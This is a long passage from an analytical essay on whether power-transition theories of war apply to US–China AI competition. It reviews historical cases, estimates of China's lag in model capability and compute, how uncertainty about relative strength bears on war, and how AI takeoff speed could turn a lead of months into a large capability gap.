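Some of the wars fit the description badly. Allison includes the Crimean War, although Russia was falling behind Britain industrially at the time. He also includes the war between Japan and the United States, whose economy in 1941 was about five times as large as Japan's. He treats the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, but in July 1914 German leaders were alarmed by the rise of Russia.

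Without the two doubtful wars, Crimea and the Pacific War, Allison still has 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71 per cent. Omitted cases could lower the rate more, because historians tend to remember rivalries that ended in great wars and overlook those that ended peacefully. China's economy passed Japan's in about 2010, for example, and the two did not fight. Adding six peaceful cases to the 14 would bring the rate down to 50 per cent, close to the 46 per cent that Houweling and Siccama found by listing every pair of major powers in advance.

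The length of the cases also inflates the count of wars. Allison treats the struggle between France and Britain from the late seventeenth to the mid-eighteenth century as one case, and codes it as war because they fought during it. If two great powers had a 10 per cent chance of war in each decade for reasons unrelated to their rankings, they would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one war in a century. Allison gives no matching list of rivalries without a rising power, so readers can't tell whether 75 per cent is unusually high.

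His cases are also almost all European, as are most of those in the statistical studies. Xinru Ma and David Kang argue in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that scholars have generalised from European history since the 1820s to the whole world, and so expect power transitions to cause more wars than they do.

### Britain and the United States

The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s, and by the early twentieth century the United States was stronger on most measures. Britain gave way in a series of disputes. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that it accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain accepted. A treaty in 1901 let the United States build and control a canal across Central America on its own, and in 1903 a tribunal settled most of the Alaskan border in America's favour after the British judge voted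 with the American side.

American satisfaction isn't the only possible explanation for why Britain and the United States avoided war. Britain already had a more dangerous rival in Germany and needed to avoid making another. It also could not have defended Canada for long. Each American demand was small enough that no single concession made Britain helpless, and Fearon's later work suggests that this kind of gradual adjustment can avoid war. The process took decades, and even then neither side ruled out a conflict. As late as 1930, the American armed forces approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire.

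A near-tie in AI would have few of these advantages. China and the United States each regard the other as their main rival, so they have no shared rival like Germany to push them together. If control of takeoff were at stake, a concession might not be small, and the two countries would not have thirty years to make the next one.

The American rise can also support either side of the argument, depending on which pair of countries a researcher studies. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, and this is the classic example of a peaceful transition. But it also overtook Germany before 1914 and went to war with it in 1917, so Houweling and Siccama list the United States among the transition states that fought. The United States entered the war when German submarines were sinking American ships, and few historians would say it did so because it had overtaken Germany.

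### The Cold War

Whether the Cold War involved a power transition depends on whether one measures power by nuclear forces or by wealth. Allison codes it as a peaceful transition. Houweling and Siccama count the United States, the Soviet Union and China as going through transitions between 1966 and 1975, and none of the three fought another top-ranking power in those years. They attribute these exceptions to nuclear deterrence.

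Of the 20 entries for a top-ranking state in a transition, 14 fought another top-ranking power during the period and six did not. Three of those six exceptions were nuclear cases. Organski had held that nuclear weapons do not deter war, and on that view the three are among the many transitions that pass without one. Three states in a single decade are too few to settle whether he was right, particularly since they were dealing with each other.

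The Korean War is also hard to classify. Chinese and American soldiers killed each other in large numbers between 1950 and 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Whether it was a great-power war, and therefore an exception to the Cold War peace, depends on whether one considers China to have been a great power by then and whether one counts secret combat.

### A crossing measured in months

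The data behind these studies are too coarse to show a shift as fast as an AI takeoff. Houweling and Siccama had capability figures only for every fifth year, so a country could have gained a large advantage and lost it within 18 months without the figures showing it. They probably missed very little, because economies and armies don't change that fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. The nearest precedent for a sudden shift is a state's acquisition of nuclear weapons, which some governments have launched attacks to prevent.

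These studies therefore can't settle whether overtaking is safer when it happens faster, but the answer makes a large difference to the estimated risk. In Houweling and Siccama's table, 46 per cent of overtaking pairs fought within a period of about twenty years, or roughly 3 per cent a year. If AI shortened the overtaking to two years and the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of war would be about 6 per cent. If the total risk is the same however long the overtaking takes, the chance would still be 46 per cent. The data fit both assumptions equally well, and neither figure is a forecast.

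There is also almost no evidence on fighting between two nuclear powers. The Soviet Union and China fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Neither clash came close to a general war. Kargil is the clearest case of war under nuclear deterrence, but it involved neither parity nor a power transition, because India was several times stronger than Pakistan and Pakistan was not about to overtake it.

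## How close the United States and China are, and whether they can tell

The historical studies link war with overtaking, so it matters whether China is overtaking the United States, and by what measure. In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. China had about a tenth of America's AI computing power, or less. Its economy was about a third smaller than America's at market exchange rates, but larger after adjusting for China's lower prices. These figures can all be right, so the two governments could easily disagree about who is stronger.

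### Months behind at the frontier

Researchers usually measure a lag by giving a Chinese model a set of tests, finding the American model that did about as well, and counting the months between their releases. But many published lags instead compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The two comparisons tend to agree because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. They can differ because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published open ones.

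The official American figures comparing countries come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include assessing American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American models. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind them, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026).

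CAISI estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 44 per cent to 78 on a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language.

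DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the tests it chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not choose tests after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad.

Two months later, the official estimate of the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cyber capability, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber.

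Comparisons of open and closed models give similar numbers. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Epoch also lists each model's country, which allows a national comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest Chinese score, 151.6, when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so China was at least five months behind on this index.

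The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capability. In July its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The lag for open models from January to September 2025 was six to ten months. It compared open models with closed ones, but both open models were Chinese and the closed models it matched them with were American. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 the best of the open models.

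80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China six and a half months behind the United States across dozens of tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
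|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Countries, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general | 4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Countries, general and cyber | About 6 months; about 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
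| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Countries, general | 6.5 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Countries, forecast | Up to 9 months |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether China is catching up. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, whereas Ahmed expects the gap to grow, and the sources use different tests. The measured lag also depends on release dates, since it is shortest on the day a Chinese company publishes its best model and then grows until the next one.

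The time since an American model reached China's current level also doesn't show how long China will need to match the newest American model. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber capability that it saw in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests how large that jump was. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none.

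By another measure there is almost no gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent on LiveBench, a public set of tests, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A small gap in scores can reflect a large gap in ability, because scores bunch together as models near full marks.

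### Computing power, chips and use

The gap in computing power is far larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while Parrack puts it at nine times. If the United States used a tenth of its chips for research, China could match that research computing under Parrack's estimate by using nearly all of its own chips. It could not under the 80,000 Hours estimate, because all of China's computing power would equal only about 6 per cent of America's.

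China trails by months, though its shortage of computing power might suggest a lag of years. Computing power doesn't convert into capability at a fixed rate. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, after using about one eighty-sixth as much computation in training. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computation. Better methods explain some of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also argues, in a joint congressional report, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the current lag understates how far behind China would be on its own.

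China also depends on others for chips. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia, working with Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch firms, produce most of the world's advanced AI computing power. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, and Chinese developers are getting better at adapting their models to domestic chips. But the shortage limits how many models China can train and how many copies it can run.

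Adoption is harder to measure because it can mean either how much a country's own firms and agencies use AI or how widely people anywhere use that country's models. American companies are ahead in sales, and 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

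Revenue misses most of the use of free models, and Chinese models are cheap to run even for those who pay. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The House committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open models and that much of this use is hard to track. A factory in Ohio that runs a Chinese model can count in favour of either country, because it adds to American output but may also come to depend on a Chinese developer.

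### Why a tie in models need not be parity in power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity only as businesses throughout the economy learn to use them. Ding thinks the usual view, that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while others catch up, is misleading for these technologies.

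His historical cases show why the difference matters. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through a much wider range of industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its success in consumer electronics and memory chips. American businesses then adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones did, and Japan never caught up.

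By this reasoning, a few months' lead in models matters less than how many hospitals, factories and government offices can use them. Ding has argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", because it ranks much lower at spreading technology through its economy than at producing it. He argued this before cheap, capable Chinese models became common, and they may have narrowed the deficit. A shortage of chips would still limit widespread use, because every user needs computing power.

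Ding's argument works better for economic strength than for weapons. A government can use a model to attack a rival's networks without waiting for thousands of firms to adopt it. Small expert teams could gain a military advantage from a short lead while the wider economy was hardly using the technology.

Beckley prefers to measure power by net rather than gross resources, which is another reason not to equate a country's AI models with its power. A large country uses much of what it has to feed its people and keep order, and only the remainder is available for competing with rivals. Qing China had a much larger economy than Britain in the early nineteenth century, but it was poor and hard to govern, and Britain defeated it in the First Opium War.

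Beckley approximates a country's net resources by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. On International Monetary Fund estimates, China's GDP is about 65 per cent of America's at market exchange rates and about 130 per cent after adjusting for prices. China has four times as many people, so its GDP per person is about 16 per cent of America's at market rates and about a third with the price adjustment. Multiplying the two ratios gives China about 10 per cent of American power at market rates, or about 40 per cent with the price adjustment.

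Beckley's formula has its own problems. At market exchange rates, it makes Switzerland several times as powerful as India, which has nuclear weapons and more than a million soldiers. The formula also depends on larger populations costing more to support, which AI could change. AI workers need only chips and electricity, not food and pensions, so a country that added them would gain output with few extra people to support. CSET suggests that AI may also turn what now look like weaknesses or curiosities into advantages, such as the data an authoritarian state collects by watching its own people.

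The table applies the 80 to 120 per cent rule for parity to several measures.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | State of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| National capability index, 2007 | About 140 per cent | Already over |
| GDP adjusted for prices | About 130 per cent | Already over |
| GDP at market exchange rates | About 65 per cent | Not yet at parity |
| Beckley's measure, adjusted for prices | About 40 per cent | Far from parity |
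| Beckley's measure, market exchange rates | About 10 per cent | Far from parity |
| AI computing power | 6 to 11 per cent | Far from parity |
| Best LiveBench score | 97 per cent | At parity now |

The table omits the lag in months because converting it to a ratio requires a growth rate. China's classification also depends on whether the ratio is rising or falling. At market exchange rates, China's GDP reached about three-quarters of America's in 2021 and has since slipped back, so on that measure China is a challenger falling further behind. A researcher could therefore classify China as rising, risen or stalled using accurate numbers.

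If historians' results about overtaking apply to whole countries, the near-tie on LiveBench is not the kind of transition they studied. National income changes slowly, and a month of strong results from DeepSeek doesn't alter it. The model scores would matter for the balance between the two countries if AI capability soon became the main source of power, but neither government can check that forecast.

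### When rivals disagree about their strength

Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars result from disagreements about relative strength and end when the fighting has shown the two sides which is stronger. Before a war, each side can count soldiers and ships, but it also has to judge its own unity, its rival's morale and whether other countries will join in. Optimism about these things can make both governments expect to win.

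William Reed linked parity to uncertainty about who would win a war in "Information, Power, and War" (2003). When one state is far stronger, both can be fairly sure who would win, even if their estimates are rough. Near parity, equally rough estimates can lead each to think it has the advantage.

Underestimating a rival is more likely to prevent a peaceful deal when the two sides are equally strong than when one is far stronger. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is its share of the two sides' combined strength, and each side underestimates its rival's strength by a third. If they are equal, each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The two estimates add up to 120 per cent, so no division of the prize satisfies both sides unless their combined losses from war would be at least 20 per cent of its value. If one side is nine times as strong, it puts its chance at 93 per cent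 and its rival thinks it has a 14 per cent chance. These add up to 107 per cent, so combined losses of about 7 per cent are enough to make a deal possible.

This gives power-transition theorists a reason to fear parity that does not depend on a dissatisfied challenger. But Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in "Mutual Optimism and War" (2007) that a confident rival's willingness to fight gives a sensible leader reason to doubt his own estimate. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends on assuming that war requires both sides' consent. A state that can start a war alone may do so before its rival has a chance to reconsider.

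Estimates of AI capability can differ widely even for the same model. DeepSeek's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, implied a lag of two months, while CAISI's tests implied eight. If a Chinese minister reads the first figure and an American official reads the second, they may disagree about the balance of power before either considers chips, factories or the armed forces.

Cyberattacks would make the real balance still harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The rival could not easily use this access to deter the state, because proving it would reveal enough for the state to find and close the breach.

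### Speed and uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger. Her chapter of the RAND collection starts from the security dilemma: when a state arms to protect itself, others may be unable to tell whether it is preparing to attack, so they arm too. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Until then, governments would know that something transformative was coming but not how close their rivals were to it.

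Getting through this period quickly could therefore be safer, if each side could see the other's progress. She also hopes that AGI would make crises less dangerous, because leaders could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If American and Chinese systems produced similar forecasts, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that shared systems could also spread shared mistakes. Better forecasts might not always reduce tensions. In Powell's example, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned what he wanted.

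Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the next chapter that speed is itself the problem. He expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage doesn't think more efficient safety work fully explains the change, because fewer known faults would then reach the public.

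Brundage worries about several kinds of crisis. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any leader understands what is happening. A state might also attack because it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, which Brundage calls preemptive rather than preventive war. During the Cold War the superpowers had years to work out how deterrence should function and to set up ways of communicating, but he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

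Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. If it is 20 years away, a faster route could remove a decade of uncertainty. If Brundage is roughly right about 2027, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would save perhaps a few months while leaving less time for testing. Kreps's case for speed is therefore weaker the nearer AGI is.

They are further apart on speed than on visibility, as this table suggests.

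| Pace of development | Each side can see the other's progress | Progress is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Kreps's preferred course; Brundage still expects accidents and cut corners | Bad on both accounts |
| Slow | Fits Brundage's call for standards and checks; removes much of the ambiguity that worries Kreps | The long uncertainty that Kreps fears |

Developing AI faster does not make progress easier to see, and a close race gives both sides reasons to hide their progress. Kreps recognises that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might decide secrecy is in its interest. Her preferred combination of fast and visible development may therefore be the hardest for two rivals to sustain.

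### How much each side can see

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if developers keep their code and data secret. This assumption is reasonable for published Chinese models, since CAISI was able to download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. CAISI also tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which reveals more of what they can do. Chinese evaluators presumably have no comparable access to closed American models. American officials can therefore see the gap more clearly than Chinese officials, who have more reason to fear being left behind.

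Even with good access, testers can get the size of the gap wrong. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also describes a possible error in the other direction. People often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and if those companies run degraded versions, the models look worse than they are. CAISI and AISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 and estimated its overall cyber capability from a single set of 41 tasks.

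The scale of training is less visible than Kreps assumes, particularly in the United States. Epoch's table has estimates of the computation used to train several Chinese models, but no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Brundage is more hopeful about measuring total computing power, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But he argues that even an exact map of them would not be enough to tell how close the two countries are. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is being used to train a model, serve customers or do military work. Better training methods also get more out of the same chips, and satellite images don't show that improvement.

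The biggest gap in the evidence is unreleased models. Every lag measured in months is based on models that companies had released or shown to testers. Epoch's table does include an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system, but without a score. In a takeoff, the most important models would be those doing AI research inside the laboratories. A company could use and improve them for months before publishing anything, so a rival would find it hardest to judge the gap during a takeoff, when it most needed to know.

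Kreps's assumption therefore holds fairly well for released models, less well for total computing power, and not at all for training methods and unreleased systems. Where it fails, her reasoning counts against speed, because rivals would be changing quickly while unable to see each other. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. Brundage wants independent audits and hardware that can confirm facts about a model without revealing its secrets. Either set of measures would help most if it were working before takeoff began.

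Even with better measurements, a government would not know how large a lead it needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. Chinese models had tested months behind American ones for a year, yet many Americans kept saying that China was catching up or might win. Qian blames a habit of treating Chinese ambitions as achievements and single successes as typical.

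People in Washington seem more inclined to underestimate the American lead than to exaggerate it, which is not the overconfidence that Blainey described. Officials who believe they are barely ahead are unlikely to start a war in the expectation of an easy victory. But they may still feel they have to speed up, and if they also believe the lead is disappearing, they have the motive for preventive attack that Levy and Fearon described. A test showing that China is eight months behind will not remove that motive if they fear where China will be in two years.

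## How takeoff turns a lead in time into a gap in power

Whether an eight-month lead is large or small depends on how much AI improves in eight months, and during takeoff it could improve a great deal.

### From months to a ratio

Suppose the follower's AI today is as capable as the leader's was L months ago, and capability doubles every D months in both countries. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's.

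| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

Under the 80 per cent rule, the follower is at parity if the leader's capability is no more than 1.25 times its own. The lag must therefore be shorter than about a third of the time capability takes to double. Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind in 2026. They would be at parity only if capability took at least 12 months to double, assuming a four-month lag, or 28 months, assuming a nine-month lag.

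For a given lead in time, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is larger when growth is faster, but it stays the same as long as both countries grow at the same steady rate. If AI doubles every month in both countries and the follower is a week behind, the leader is 1.2 times as capable at the start and still 1.2 times as capable a year later, when both have improved about 4,000-fold. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, points out that the same is true of whole economies. The ratio increases only if growth speeds up or the leader grows faster than the follower.

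A shortage of chips could make the follower grow more slowly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models AI labour as computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. More labour speeds up research, but twice the labour gives less than twice the progress because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose the leader has nine times the follower's computing power and this makes its research three times as fast, so its AI doubles every four months and the follower's every 12. The ratio between them then quadruples every year, even though neither country's growth rate is rising.

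China has stayed within months of the United States despite a computing power disadvantage of about that size, partly by learning from American models. The examples below assume that both countries follow the same path a fixed number of months apart, which probably requires the follower to keep copying the leader.

### When growth speeds up

A single increase in speed widens the gap only until the follower makes the same change. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from 12 months to four, and the follower's does the same six months later. The ratio between them rises from 1.4 to 2.8 during those six months and then stays there.

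If growth keeps speeding up, the gap widens. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising this way, a leader with a six-month head start is about six times as capable as the follower after six months and about 54 times as capable after a year.

Many economic models of AI research produce an even more extreme path, in which capability rises towards infinity at a definite date. In the simplest version, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 plus the lag divided by the leader's remaining time before that date. With a six-month lag, the ratio is 1.25 when the leader has two years left, 2 at six months, and 7 at one month. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite, but the models could still describe a large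 part of the rise before something stops it.

Ord thinks this path is harder to achieve than the models suggest, because improvement happens in rounds. In each round, an AI system helps design its successor, which the developer then trains and tests. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". A finite number of rounds can't produce infinite capability, however much each one adds, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period, for example by halving each time. He considers that very unlikely, since training a model or building a chip takes some minimum time.

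Growth can still speed up for a long time before it reaches that minimum. A follower six months behind is one round behind if each round takes six months, and 26 rounds behind if each takes a week. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. Officials could judge how much a lead in months was worth better from those times than from a benchmark score.

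Some improvements to AI take much longer than others. In Ord's examples, changing the software around a model takes seconds, developing better training methods takes months, and developing a new way of printing chips takes decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes improvements in AI software from improvements in chip technology and from the production of more chips. A takeoff in software could widen a laboratory's lead within months. A takeoff that depended on making chips would be limited by how fast factories could produce them, which would give the follower more time to respond.

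Even a fixed increase in speed could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, developers would make a decade of ordinary progress each year. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

### When growth levels off

Ord thinks a takeoff could plausibly go through several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research, then the growth rate rises as AI does more of the research. Once each round of improvement is about as short as it can be, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and growth slows.

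The next table shows a simplified case. Both countries' AI doubles in capability every 12 months at first, then every month for a year, and then stops improving. The follower goes through the same stages six months after the leader.

| Month | What has happened | Leader's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leader's AI starts doubling every month | 1.4 |
| 3 | | 9.5 |
| 6 | The follower's AI starts doubling every month | 64 |
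| 12 | The leader reaches the ceiling | 64 |
| 15 | | 8 |
| 18 | The follower reaches the ceiling | 1 |

The leader is more than ten times as capable for just under a year, and then the follower catches up. A leader that wanted lasting dominance would have to use its advantage during that year. Forethought suggests it might seize unclaimed resources, above all solar energy in space. A country that had temporarily grown to 90 per cent of the world economy could try to take 90 per cent of those resources, to stay ahead after others had copied its technology.

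The two countries might not reach the same ceiling. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that current chips can do, the best that current kinds of algorithm can do with a given amount of computation, and the data available for training. If the limit is on how much each chip can produce, the follower eventually matches the leader's efficiency but still has fewer chips. With a ninth of the computing power, it would have a ninth of the AI labour even after its models had caught up.

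### Which theory fits which path

Each of these paths resembles a situation that one of the theories of war describes.

| Path | Leader's ratio | Nearest situation in the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, short lag | Constant, below 1.25 | A balance of power |
| Steady growth, long lag | Constant, well above 1.25 | Organski's clear lead |
| The lead changes hands | Moves above and below 1 | A series of power transitions |
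| Growth keeps speeding up | Widens | The commitment problem, with the follower losing ground |
| Growth levels off | Closes | The commitment problem, with the leader losing ground |

The lead could alternate between the two countries if each improved in jumps. Suppose each releases a new model once a year, four times as capable as its last, and their releases are six months apart. Each country then has AI twice as capable as its rival's for half of every year. Power-transition theorists might see a dangerous overtaking every six months. Fearon's argument is more reassuring, because a country that expects to be ahead again within months has little reason to fight now, unless its rival could win outright before then.

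The bottom two rows can belong to the same takeoff. In the example that levels off, the follower has most reason to fear the future around month 0, when the two countries are still close and it can see that the leader is about to pull away. Around month 12, the leader is 64 times as capable but knows this advantage will last only about six more months. The leader then has its own reason to act, and is much more likely to succeed.

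### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's index of general capability 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain.

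If each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in capability, the doubling time has roughly halved. A doubling time of 12 months would now be a little over six, and the leader's ratio over a country six months behind would have risen from 1.4 to 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true increase in speed were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, which would give ratios of 1.6 and 2.8. On this calculation, the acceleration so far matters but is far too small to produce a ratio of 64.

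The measured increase also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, and came to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. One explanation METR gives for that lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

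Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is more suspicious, pointing to METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's plans to go public that month. He also describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

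If McCandlish is right that the redacted details would help other developers, Anthropic has found methods that Chinese laboratories may not have. Keeping them secret protects the lead but leaves Chinese officials to guess its size.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. But Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in research work, because AI help doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. If so, those other inputs limit progress, and a country with few chips would gain less from automating its researchers.

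OpenAI's measurements of its own research also show rapid but uneven progress. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models, and people remained central to the research.

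METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but it saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

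A year of faster progress could be a single step up in speed or the start of continuing acceleration, and the gap between two countries would change very differently in each case. Ord shows that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether capability is heading towards an explosion, because that depends on what happens later. METR's estimates also come from one American company, so they don't show whether Chinese research is speeding up by the same amount.

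Measurements don't show the time lag between the two countries growing. In cyber capability, the UK's AISI found that the best open models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in July 2026. But if frontier progress in cyber had also become 1.9 times as fast, a lag of four to seven months would equal about eight to 13 months of progress at the old pace. A country can therefore fall further behind in capability even as its lag in months shrinks.

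### From AI capability to economic power

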